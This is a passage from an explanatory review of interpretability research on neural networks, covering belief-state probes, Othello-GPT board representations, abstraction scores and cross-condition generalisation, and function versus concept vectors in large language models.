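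Emneby and colleagues then fitted probes with a range of penalties and chose the one whose interventions worked best. This probe recovered the beliefs less accurately, but changing activity along its directions moved the output mostly as the theory predicted. The squared error of the changed output was 0.002, compared with 0.214 for the ordinary probe. So the Mess3 network has directions that encode the belief and affect the output. But the belief in Mess3 can be calculated from the next-symbol probabilities, so a network that stored only those probabilities would pass the same test.

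A stronger test has to change a part of the belief that doesn't affect the next-symbol probabilities, then look at later predictions. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, built artificial processes for this purpose. The hidden state had two parts, and a later stage of training would reward answers about only one of them. Some of the belief about the other part affected predictions only for symbols after the next one. The researchers took pairs of histories that differed only in this unrewarded part and swapped the corresponding activity between them in a recurrent network. The network's later predictions changed in the same way as those of an ideal predictor after the same swap.

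This is the clearest evidence here that a network can use information its present output does not contain. The evidence for large language models is less direct. Li, Zheng and colleagues cite Balcells and colleagues (2026), who found that open language models build up belief states for a process that appears only in the prompt, and that these states play a causal role in the models' computation. Li, Zheng and colleagues also used probes to read the parts of the belief states that do not show in the next-token prediction from three pairs of Qwen models, before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

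They also showed that a network can keep such a representation after it stops using it. They trained the recurrent network further on example answers that ignored the second part of the hidden state. Probes could still recover about half of the information that does not affect the next symbol, but the effect of that information on later predictions fell to 1% of its earlier level. A unit can therefore be emergent while having almost no causal role.

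### Othello-GPT

In a board game, a complete record of the moves determines the position, so the belief state is just the board position. Shai and colleagues suggest that this explains why networks trained on game records come to represent boards.

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained to predict the next move in records of Othello games. It never received a picture of the board or the rules. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so the record of moves doesn't directly show who owns a square. The network still produced legal moves almost every time, even after the researchers removed a quarter of all possible games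 from its training data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the experiments in detail.

The legal moves do not determine the board. Consider four squares in a row, with black to play:

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First board | empty | white | black | black |
| Second board | empty | white | white | black |

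On both boards, black may play on square 1 and nowhere else in the row. If the rest of the board is the same and the other lines allow the same moves, a network that gives equal probability to every legal move produces the same output for both. A unit for the colour of square 3 would then be emergent, for the same reason as the unit for S_R.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but probes with an extra layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes were almost perfect at classifying whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes had done badly with the labels "black" and "white" because the network represents each disc relative to the player about to move, who changes every turn.

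Both teams also edited the network's representation of the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed a disc from one colour to the other, and Nanda and colleagues erased a disc that a player had already placed. In each case, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This shows that the board representation helps cause the network's choice of moves, but not that it is the only cause. Li and colleagues note that later studies of Othello-GPT found that it also uses a variety of brittle rules of thumb. Nanda and colleagues saw the network rely less on the board representation in the last few moves of a game, and suggested that simpler rules take less computation when few squares are left.

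### Boards that allow the same moves

A network trained to produce legal moves may treat two boards with the same legal moves as more alike than they are. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this through the network's behaviour, without examining its inner units. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and briefly trained a copy of an Othello network on 100 labelled positions. They did this with 100 different sets of labels and compared the copies' predictions on positions not used in this training. If a network applies what it learned about the board to new tasks, two sequences of moves that lead to the same board should get the same prediction, and sequences that lead to different boards should get unrelated ones.

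The researchers scored both properties on a scale from 0 to 1. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to play had given the network no helpful tendency to rely on the state of the board.

Vafa and colleagues then divided the pairs of different boards into those that had the same legal moves and those that did not. The trained transformer scored 0.458 for telling apart boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for the rest. The other four kinds of network they tested showed the same pattern. When they trained networks to reconstruct the whole board, the boards these networks produced often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of moves. So the networks tend to merge boards that have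 the same legal moves, but only partially, because a network that treated such boards as identical would have scored 0.

These results need not conflict with those from probes that read the board almost perfectly, because the two methods measure different things. A probe can use many labelled examples to find the best direction, while Vafa and colleagues tested which distinctions a network uses by default after 100 examples. With more data, their trained transformer did much better than one starting from random weights, so it evidently held information about the board that it could use. It predicted which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4%, and whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half with 96.5%, against 85.5%.

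An experiment by Li, Zheng and colleagues suggests how information can be readable yet hard to reuse. They froze networks after further training and counted the steps that a new linear readout needed to learn the unrewarded part of the hidden state. The readout took longer when the network's activity varied less with that part. Once this variance had fallen by a factor of 200, learning was as slow as with an untrained network, although a probe could still recover the information with an R² of 0.93. Something similar may have happened in Vafa and colleagues' networks to the colours of Othello discs that don't affect the next move, but nobody has measured this.

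In a second test, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted each planet's next position with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet and r is the distance between them. The transformer's force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. They found the correct law every time when they applied the same search to the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

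The small mass of planets explains only part of this failure. A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass has almost no effect on its path, so training gave the network little evidence about the mass and little benefit from computing it. But for our own solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. The rescaled force depends only on where the planet is relative to the sun, and both positions were in the input. The network still did badly after training on 1% of the true forces. Evidently it could predict orbits well without tending to use the quantities that explain them. This result doesn't show whether some unit inside the network tracked the force, which would take a probe and an intervention to test.

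### Whether serving later outputs makes a unit a copy

Beckmann and Queloz argue that a network learns to distinguish between inputs only when doing so helps it predict the output: "Input-differentiation is wholly subservient to output-differentiation." For example, a language model learns to separate texts about the Golden Gate Bridge from texts about the Brooklyn Bridge because this helps it predict what comes next.

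A distinction that a network learns only to improve its outputs need not be a copy of its present output. After "01", for example, the unit for S_R does not help predict the next symbol, which is 50/50 either way, but it does help predict the symbol after that. Training also rewards that later prediction, and in both recurrent networks and transformers, later steps draw on activity from earlier ones. Training can therefore adjust the weights behind the unit to improve an output that the network has not yet given. The unit is learned entirely for its effect on outputs, even though it cannot be computed from the present output.

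A very simple function recovers the probability of S_R from predictions two symbols ahead, because it is exactly twice the chance that the next two symbols are "00". The probability could therefore be called a copy of a longer output, but the network doesn't give those predictions when it reads "01". Getting the chance of "00" would require noting the probability of 0, running the network again on "010", and multiplying the two results. If "output" included everything the network would predict after every possible continuation, no belief state could be emergent, because two belief states that predict the same thing in every future are no different to an ideal predictor. The condition would then exclude the cases it was meant to pick out. It is more useful to compare a unit with the output at the same step, and to say separately which later outputs it affects.

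A unit can also help produce the present output without copying it. Unit A, from the network trained on mislabelled squares, differs from the answer on 40 pictures, but it helps with the other 960, which explains why training would produce it.

As a claim about learning, Beckmann and Queloz's view fits much of the Othello evidence. Li, Hopkins and colleagues compared a network trained on random legal games with one trained on championship games. In the network trained on random games, only the squares that made a move legal had much influence on the choice of that move. In the one trained on championship games, distant squares also mattered, as they do to expert players. The view also fits the partial merging of boards, since a difference between two boards with the same legal moves matters only later in the game, and the network's weaker reliance on the board in the last few moves, when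 little play remains for the colours of the discs to affect.

The claim holds less well for everything a network contains. Abdullah X's untrained transformers separated hidden states about as well as trained ones. Networks can also retain distinctions that their outputs no longer depend on. Li, Zheng and colleagues erased the information that neither the reward nor the next symbol depended on, but only by training for ten times as many steps with strong pressure to shrink all the weights. After ordinary further training, more than half of that information was still readable in their transformers. A probe may therefore find a distinction that the network's outputs once depended on, or one that they never did.

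## Abstraction as a direction that stays the same across contexts

An abstraction stays the same when other properties of the case vary. Neuroscientists developed two measures of this, and interpretability researchers now apply both to artificial networks.

### The abstraction score

Suppose a network receives four kinds of picture: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Averaging a layer's activity over many pictures of one kind gives a point in activation space. Subtracting the point for red circles from the point for red squares gives u_red, the direction that separates the shapes among red pictures. The same subtraction for blue pictures gives u_blue. The abstraction score for shape is the cosine of the angle between these directions:

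α = (u_red · u_blue) / (|u_red| × |u_blue|)

The score is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The name comes from *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026); neuroscientists call the same quantity the parallelism score. A well-known example is that in word vectors, the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man".

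The other measure is cross-condition generalization. A researcher trains a shape probe on red pictures only and tests it on blue ones. An ordinary test also uses new pictures, but of the same four kinds as the training pictures, so a probe can pass even if the network encodes shape differently in each colour.

Yang and colleagues derive a link between the two measures. Let σ be the standard deviation of the blue pictures' projections onto the red direction, and suppose these projections follow a bell curve around each shape's average. Then

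error on blue pictures ≈ Φ(−α × |u_blue| / 2σ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If |u_blue| is 4σ, the error is about 2% for α = 1, 16% for α = 0.5, 50% for α = 0 and 98% for α = −1. The formula puts the threshold halfway between the blue squares and the blue circles. A probe that keeps its threshold from the red pictures may do worse.

### A flat square and four orthogonal points

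Two simple layouts show why a readable property need not be an abstract one.

| | Flat square | Four orthogonal points |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Red circle | (−1, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Blue square | (1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

In the flat square, both shape directions are (2, 0), so the score is 1. With four orthogonal points, u_red is (1, −1, 0, 0) and u_blue is (0, 0, 1, −1). Their dot product is 0, so the score is 0.

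A linear probe can still read shape perfectly from the four orthogonal points. The weights (1, −1, 1, −1) give 1 for both kinds of square and −1 for both kinds of circle. But a probe trained only on red pictures learns the weights (1, −1, 0, 0), which give 0 for every blue picture. Linear probes on this layer can therefore reach 100% accuracy in an ordinary test but only chance accuracy in a cross-condition test.

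A linear probe can read any grouping of the four kinds from the orthogonal layout. For example, the weights (1, −1, −1, 1) separate red squares and blue circles from the other two kinds, which no linear probe can do in the flat square. Suppose we bend the flat square slightly by adding a third coordinate, 0.3 for red squares and blue circles and −0.3 for the rest. A probe can then read this grouping from the third coordinate, provided the activity isn't too noisy. The shape direction also stays similar across colors, since the directions for the two colors become (2, 0, 0.6) and (2, 0, −0.6), which have a cosine of 0.83.

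The third coordinate is an interaction, a part of the activity that depends on the combination of shape and colour. Let ν be the squared length of the interaction part divided by the squared length of the part that depends on shape alone. If the parts are at right angles, then

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

The value of ν is 0 for the flat square, 0.09 for the bent one and 1 for the four orthogonal points.

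The score ignores the lengths of the two directions. This matters most for a single neuron, where u_red and u_blue are single numbers and the score can only be 1 or −1 (or undefined, if either number is 0). In the example with mislabelled squares, suppose 100 of the 500 circles are dark, including the 40 with a false label. Unit B's average activity is 1 for squares of any shade, 0 for light circles and 0.4 for dark circles. The difference between squares and circles is therefore 1 among light pictures and 0.6 among dark ones. Both differences are positive, so the score across shades is 1, even though the unit is active for 40% of the dark circles. A cross-condition test would reveal these errors.

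### Where the measures came from

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, applied both measures to recordings of 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Every 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image reversed without warning. After experiencing a switch with one or more images, the monkeys did better than chance on images they had not yet seen since the switch, which suggests that they kept track of a hidden context.

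Shortly after an image appeared, a linear probe could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but its cross-condition accuracy was at chance. The layout of four orthogonal points is therefore a realistic possibility. In another prefrontal area, just before the image appeared, ordinary accuracy was also about 90%, but cross-condition accuracy was about 80%.

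On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition accuracy for context was lower by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.065 to 0.069 in the two prefrontal areas. Ordinary decoding accuracy was lower by 0.053 to 0.069. This drop was not significant, but the estimates were about three times as noisy. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the monkeys' performance depended on the geometry more than on the amount of readable information.

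A code can also generalize across some conditions but not others. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded neurons while people chased virtual prey with a joystick. The codes for a person's own position, the prey and the direction of gaze largely shared the same axes. But a classifier trained on gaze did not generalize significantly to prey the person had not chosen to chase, and the directions for gaze and the unchosen prey were close to orthogonal.

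### Abstraction that comes from the labels

Bernardi and colleagues also trained a network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was greater than 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. A linear probe could read all 35 divisions almost perfectly from the last hidden layer, but only the two that the network was trained to report showed significant cross-condition generalization.

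Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, prove that this must happen under certain conditions. They consider a network with one hidden layer and one output for each property. In the example with coloured shapes, the target for the shape output is +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and the target for the colour output is +1 for red and −1 for blue. If the network has reached a global minimum, which is the lowest possible value of the quantity that training minimises, its hidden layer has an abstraction score of exactly 1 for every property. The theorem makes these assumptions:

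- The training targets are exactly the properties in question.
- Every combination of properties has the same number of training examples.
- Inputs from different classes are uncorrelated, or the inputs vary at least as strongly with the target properties as in any other way that distinguishes the classes.
- Training minimises the squared error plus a small penalty on the squares of all the weights.
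- The hidden layer is wide enough. Two neurons per property suffice for ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative sums with zero.

With two properties, four neurons are enough. At the minimum of the training objective, one is active for squares, one for circles, one for red pictures and one for blue pictures. Up to a constant factor, the hidden activity is (1, 0, 1, 0) for a red square, (0, 1, 1, 0) for a red circle, (1, 0, 0, 1) for a blue square and (0, 1, 0, 1) for a blue circle. The shape direction is (1, −1, 0, 0) in both colours. The network could also produce the right answers with a separate neuron for each of the four kinds of picture, but the penalty on the weights would be larger.

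When the four inputs were orthogonal, their abstraction score was 0, so all of the abstraction came from the labels. The hidden neurons are also copies of the output in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense. The shape output y is +1 or −1, shrunk slightly by the penalty, and the activity of the neuron for squares is (1 + y)/2. A layer can therefore have a perfect abstraction score even if every neuron in it is a copy of the output.

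The theorem holds even if the labels describe nothing in the inputs. Suppose the training pictures are all uncorrelated and the labels are assigned at random, with every combination of labels equally common. The assumptions still hold, so the hidden layer scores 1 for each label on the training pictures. But the network could do no better than guess on new pictures, because the labels don't depend on anything in them.

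Wang and colleagues also trained networks by ordinary gradient descent, and the score rose to about 1, so the result holds for solutions that training reaches in practice. Their guarantee is weaker for networks with several hidden layers. For these networks, they show that the abstract solution is a local minimum, meaning it is better than any solution close to it, but they don't show that it is the best overall.

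### How inputs and targets combine

The labels in Wang and colleagues' theorem are perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues ask what happens when both inputs and targets depart from abstraction to some degree. They write νx for the inputs' ratio of interaction to shape, and νy for the targets' ratio. In a linear network, which has no activation function, with one hidden layer, the score approaches

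α = (1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy))

as training continues.

The square root comes from how the two parts of the hidden activity grow. Let λ be the strength of one part, such as shape, and let C be that part's strength in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the targets. Late in training, λ grows at a rate proportional to C/λ, so λ² grows at a constant rate proportional to C, and λ is proportional to √C. The interaction's strength follows the same rule. The ratio of the interaction's strength to that of shape is therefore √(νx·νy), which replaces ν in the earlier formula.

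Suppose the inputs are four orthogonal points, so νx = 1, and the network produces three outputs: +1 or −1 for shape, +1 or −1 for colour, and half the product of the first two. The third output is an interaction with half the length of the shape part, so νy = 0.25. The square root of 1 × 0.25 is 0.5, and the final score is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3.

Swapping the two values gives the same final score, 1/3. The inputs now have a fairly consistent shape direction, with νx = 0.25, and the network has a separate output for each of the four kinds of picture, so νy = 1.

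| νx | νy | Score of the inputs | Score of the targets | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row the shared shape direction comes from the labels, and in the second row it comes from the pictures. The hidden layer's score alone is not enough to distinguish these networks. The score of the raw inputs would be enough here, since it is 0 in one case and 0.6 in the other. Researchers take the same precaution when they compare a probe on a trained network with a probe on the input.

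The derivation assumes that the classes are symmetric, that their shape, colour and interaction parts are at right angles, and that the output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden layer. It also describes the end of very long training. When νx·νy is less than 1 and the score starts below its final value, the score rises above that value and then falls back to it. The smaller the starting weights, the closer the peak comes to 1 and the longer the score stays near it. Both networks with a final score of 1/3 could therefore look almost perfectly abstract for most of a realistic training run.

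Inputs and targets have equal influence only when there is one hidden layer. If there are L hidden layers and each amplifies the signal by the same factor, Yang and colleagues' result for the last layer is equivalent to replacing √(νx·νy) with

νx^(1/(L+1)) × νy^(L/(L+1))

With three hidden layers, the score is 0.48 when νx = 1 and νy = 0.25, and 0.17 when the two values are swapped. In a deep network, the last layer's abstraction therefore reflects the targets more than the inputs. In small image networks trained on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres, scores were higher in later layers and in deeper networks, as the theory predicts.

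Yang and colleagues looked for a similar trend in the visual system of macaque monkeys, recorded while the monkeys saw boats, tables, fruits and animals. They trained a probe for limbs or legs on one pair of categories and tested it on the other. Its accuracy was 0.371 in an earlier visual area and 0.599 in a later one. Accuracy below 0.5 means the direction tended to reverse between the pairs. The later area was clearly better, but 0.599 is still far from the accuracy expected of a fully shared direction.

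### Networks with ReLU

In a linear network, perfectly abstract targets always lead to a final score of 1, whatever the inputs. Yang and colleagues show that this isn't true of very wide networks with ReLU. When νy = 0 and shape and colour are equally strong, the score before the activation function reaches 1 only if νx is at most 1. Their equations give a score of 0 when νx is about 3.5 and −1/3 when it is about 6.5, and the score approaches −1 as νx grows further. When νx is large, the difference between squares and circles in the inputs mostly reverses from one colour to the other, and perfectly abstract targets aren't enough to correct this.

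This fits Wang and colleagues' theorem, which also covers ReLU networks. Uncorrelated inputs have νx = 1, and inputs that vary more strongly with the target properties have a lower νx, so all the inputs in the theorem are on the favourable side of the limit. Outside that range, a ReLU network's score depends more on the inputs and less on the targets than a linear network's score does.

Yang and colleagues also compare the activity just before an activation function with the activity just after it. For ReLU and some related functions, the score afterwards equals the score before multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, so the activation function can lower a positive score but never raise it. The proof assumes a very wide layer whose activity follows a normal distribution before the activation function. Wang and colleagues' solution does not meet this assumption, because its neurons receive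 only sums that are zero or positive. ReLU leaves these sums unchanged.

### DINOv3 and Gemma 4

If activation functions weaken abstraction, removing one should strengthen it. Yang and colleagues tested this on DINOv3, a large vision network, using 4,000 pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. In each of the network's 24 blocks in turn, they replaced the activation function with one that returns its input unchanged, then measured the score for shape right after that block. The score rose or stayed the same each time. In the unmodified network, the score generally rose from early to late layers. DINOv3 was trained without human labels, so this abstraction can't have come from shape labels.

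For language, the researchers used a small version of Gemma 4, Google's family of open models. The property was which of two languages a word belonged to, and the context was the word's meaning. Each of the 18 language pairs had 80 word pairs, such as "water" and "agua". For each word pair, the researchers subtracted the model's activity for one word from its activity for the other, which gave 80 directions per language pair. They then averaged the cosine over all 3,160 pairs of these directions.

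| Average over 18 language pairs | Unmodified | Last activation function removed |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction score | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Probe accuracy on new word pairs | 0.944 | 0.953 |

The score rose for all 18 language pairs, but the gain in accuracy was small. Each test used 80 words, so one word changes accuracy by 1.25 percentage points, and the average gain was less than one word per pair. Accuracy fell only for French and Spanish, from 0.850 to 0.838, a difference of one word.

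A score of 0.207 is consistent with a probe that is right 94% of the time, because the score compares single word pairs, and each pair has peculiarities that have nothing to do with language. Suppose every direction has length 1 and is the sum of a shared part and an independent part of its own. An average cosine of 0.207 then means that the squared length of the shared part is 0.207 and that of the individual part is 0.793. Each probe was trained on 40 word pairs, and averaging 40 directions reduces the squared length of the individual part to 0.793/40, or about 0.02. The cosine between the average and the shared direction is then √(0.207/0.227), or about 0.95. Single examples can therefore have a low score even when they share a clear common direction, and scores are comparable only if researchers averaged over similar numbers of examples.

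### Whether the geometry helps a network

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) adapted the monkeys' task to text. A model saw a made-up word such as "baf", answered "left" or "right", and was told whether it had won $25, $5 or nothing. The task had two hidden contexts with opposite correct answers, and it switched between them without warning. A model that infers the switch from one mistake can answer the other words correctly the first time it sees them in the new context. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the model did significantly better than chance on the trial after its first mistake.

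The context is neither written in the text nor a copy of the model's answer, since "left" is correct for some words in either context. In sessions with inference, the score for context across different words was higher than in other sessions (0.495 against 0.407), as was cross-condition accuracy (0.850 against 0.754). Ordinary decoding accuracy was also higher (0.862 against 0.788), so this comparison again doesn't separate a change in geometry from a general improvement in decoding.

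An intervention by Zeng and Wang gives better evidence. They trained the models to make the directions for context, response and outcome more parallel, without training them to predict the task's text. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. The training also gave the models information about the task, because it had to group the trials by their hidden context. But applying it only to the lower layers raised accuracy by 0.048, compared with 0.206 for the higher layers. Task information alone was therefore not enough, and it mattered which layers had the parallel directions.

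Ordinary training on the text of the task worked better still. It raised the share of sessions with inference to 76.1%, and the score for context rose from 0.481 to 0.638, although nothing in the training rewarded parallel directions. Bernardi and colleagues had found something similar in a network that learned a simulated version of the monkeys' task from rewards. In a considerable fraction of runs, its last layer represented the context abstractly, although neither the input nor the output stated it. So training can produce an unlabelled abstraction if the network needs it to answer correctly.

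### Whether an inherited abstraction counts

A high score shows that a direction is stable across the contexts a researcher has tried, so a probe trained in one of them should work in the others. This is useful, for instance, to someone who wants to use a probe as a safety monitor. But the direction may be stable entirely because of the labels the network was trained on, and a sceptic could then say that the network has only reproduced its training target in an inner layer.

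One reply is that where an abstraction came from doesn't change what it is. People learn many concepts from labels, as when a parent points at shapes and names them. *The shape of our thoughts*, an essay by researchers who studied neurons in the human hippocampus, describes an abstract format that arose both in people who worked out a hidden rule from experience and in people who learned it from verbal instructions. It would be odd to say that only the people without instructions had an abstraction. By the same reasoning, the neuron for squares in Wang and colleagues' network represents an abstraction, even though the network learned it from labels.

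The reply is convincing when the labels follow a real property, but less convincing when they are assigned at random. With random labels, the score on the training pictures is still 1, but the "squares" have only their label in common. Testing on new pictures would distinguish the two cases, because only a property present in the pictures can carry over to new ones.

A consistent mistake, such as labelling every dark circle "square", could produce a direction for "square or dark" that carries over perfectly to new pictures and is the same for red and blue ones. Its score across colours would be as high as that of a direction for true squareness. The researcher would see the difference only by comparing light pictures with dark ones, because this direction does not separate dark squares from dark circles. The meaning of a unit's high score therefore depends on which contexts the researcher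 varied, and in a language model these include the format of the question.

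## Driving the output versus holding a concept across formats

A unit may encode a property in the same direction in every context and still do nothing in the network. Researchers therefore look for units that change the output when altered, and often treat a successful intervention as evidence that a unit represents a concept. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A unit represents a concept only if the network uses the unit.
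2. If altering the unit changes the output in a way that fits the concept, the network uses the unit.
3. So a unit that changes the output in this way represents the concept.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise makes use necessary for representing a concept, but the conclusion requires use to be sufficient. Similarly, a car needs fuel to run, but a car with fuel may still not run.

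### A unit that only promotes a word

The last layer of a language model provides a counterexample. The model's score for "hot" is the dot product of its last internal state and a list of weights, which we can treat as a direction. If this direction has length 1, adding three times it to the state raises the score by exactly 3, whatever the text is about. If the other scores stay the same, the odds of "hot" rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, so a probability of 1% becomes about 17%.

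This intervention is one of the most reliable, but the direction only promotes a word. It has the same effect whether "hot" means warm, spicy or stolen. Suppose the model has to give the opposite of "cold". The right answer is "hot" in an English prompt, "chaud" in a French one, and perhaps "b" in a multiple-choice question. The projection onto the direction for "hot" is high only in the first case, although the relation between the words is the same in all three.

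### The causal condition

Li and colleagues consider a representation's causal role only after a researcher has found that it is both learned and emergent. Even then, the representation would not affect the output if the later layers did not use it.

Their stronger condition is that the world model M determines the whole output. In their notation, f₂ computes the output from the internal state z, and g reads the model from z. The model is "causally complete" if there is a function φ₂ such that

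φ₂(g(z)) = f₂(z)

Li and colleagues think this may be possible for networks trained on artificial tasks such as modular addition, but unlikely for ChatGPT. Their weaker condition concerns one aspect of the output, which a function h picks out:

φ₂(g(z)) = h(f₂(z))

For the sentiment neuron, h is a human reader's judgement of whether the generated text is favourable. The aspect must vary from input to input, because otherwise a constant φ₂ would suffice.

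These equations can seem to hold on ordinary inputs even when they are false. Suppose two neurons are both active for squares and inactive for circles, but the later layers read only the second. The output can then be calculated from the first neuron for every picture, so the equation seems to hold. But if a researcher switches off the first neuron while the network processes a square, the network still outputs "square", and the equation fails. Li and colleagues therefore suggest testing the equations on internal states that no input produces.

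The direction for "hot" meets the weaker condition exactly. If h picks out the score for "hot", then h(f₂(z)) equals the projection g(z), and φ₂ makes no change. But the direction is not emergent, because the same score is enough to recover it. The causal condition therefore excludes representations that later layers ignore, and a separate condition excludes copies of the output. Neither condition requires a unit to respond to the same concept in different formats.

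### Function vectors and concept vectors

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether the parts of a language model that drive its answers also represent a concept in the same way across formats. They used Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation between words, followed by a new word for the model to complete. The seven relations were antonym, synonym, category (apple → fruit), cause and effect (rain → wet), translation, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. There were 50 prompts for each relation in each format, or 1,050 in all.

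The researchers studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to the current one. They ranked the heads in two ways.

The first ranking used causal effect. A normal prompt might contain "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?", to which the answer is "dirty". A corrupted prompt breaks the pattern, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?". The researchers ran the model on the corrupted prompt but replaced one head's output with its average output on normal prompts. They then measured

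effect = P(correct answer with the replacement) − P(correct answer without it)

A function vector, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads with the largest average effects.

The second ranking was based on similarity and didn't use the model's answers. For each head, the researchers calculated the cosine between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They measured how well these cosines correlated with a table that had a 1 for each pair with the same relation and a 0 for every other pair. About two-thirds of the pairs with the same relation have different formats, so a head that encodes "antonym in English" and "antonym in multiple choice" separately can't score very high. Adding up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector.

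In all four models, the two rankings shared no heads in their top five and at most four in their top twenty. The top heads in both rankings were in similar layers, however, so the difference is not just between early and late processing.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In the larger Llama model, they clustered by question type, with an average cosine of 0.90 within a cluster. Concept vectors clustered by relation, but their average cosine within a question type was still 0.55, so they kept some information about the format. The multiple-choice function vectors still formed a separate cluster when the researchers had the model write out the chosen word instead of its letter, so the letter answers alone do not explain the separation.

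As with the language directions in Gemma 4, function vectors from different formats can be nearly orthogonal and still share a component. If a shared component representing the relation accounts for 5% of each vector's squared length and the remaining parts are orthogonal, the cosine is only 0.05.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that something like this is true. The researchers took a head's average output on multiple-choice prompts and inserted it into corrupted open-ended English prompts. The best head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23 on average. In the opposite direction, the best head raised it by only 0.02. Subtracting each format's average from its vectors before comparing them would be a fairer test of whether the two formats' vectors share a component that represents the relation.

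### Steering with the two kinds of vector

The researchers next added the vectors to the model's activity as it processed ambiguous prompts. Each prompt mixed three examples of one relation with two examples of English-to-French translation. Without the added vectors, the larger Llama model tended to translate. For "salty", it gave a probability of 49% to the beginning of the French word "salé" and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which continuation gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector.

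| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su", the start of "sucré", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model start its answer like a multiple-choice answer. It strongly affected the output, but on this prompt it didn't promote opposites. The concept vector favoured the English antonym whichever format it came from. Across the other relations and models, function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

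A further test makes it unlikely that the concept vector stands for "English antonym". The researchers wrote ambiguous prompts in Spanish and added a concept vector taken from English prompts. The model then favoured Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). Evidently the vector strengthened the antonym relation and the prompt determined the language.

Concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples, and replacing the outputs of their heads didn't repair corrupted prompts. Opiełka and colleagues infer that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that is already in the prompt. They suggest that the heads behind concept vectors may detect a relation that the other heads then carry out, or may belong to a backup circuit that normally has no effect.

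Concept vectors may play a larger role than the experiments showed, because replacing one head at a time could miss a group of heads that matter only together. But the researchers multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15 before adding them, because this worked best. Such large additions may affect the output through a route the model rarely uses, so successful steering is weak evidence that concept vectors matter in ordinary prompts.

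### "Antonym" and "next"

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), compared relations between word meanings with relations of order. The researchers searched the two Llama models for heads that represented "previous" and "next" consistently across tasks. One task used familiar lists, as in "Monday → Tuesday". Others showed a row of letters or words containing a star, and the model had to give the item just before or after the star, ignoring any dots.

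The best head's similarity score was 0.75 for antonyms, categories and translation, but no head scored above 0.16 for "previous" and "next". The larger model still answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the star questions correctly, so it must have had some way of doing these tasks that didn't depend on one shared direction for "next".

The comparison isn't quite even, because the relation between opposites stays the same in a multiple-choice question, whereas the day after Monday and the letter to the right of a star are "next" in different senses. The method also detects only linear structure, as the researchers acknowledge, so it could miss a shared representation of another kind.

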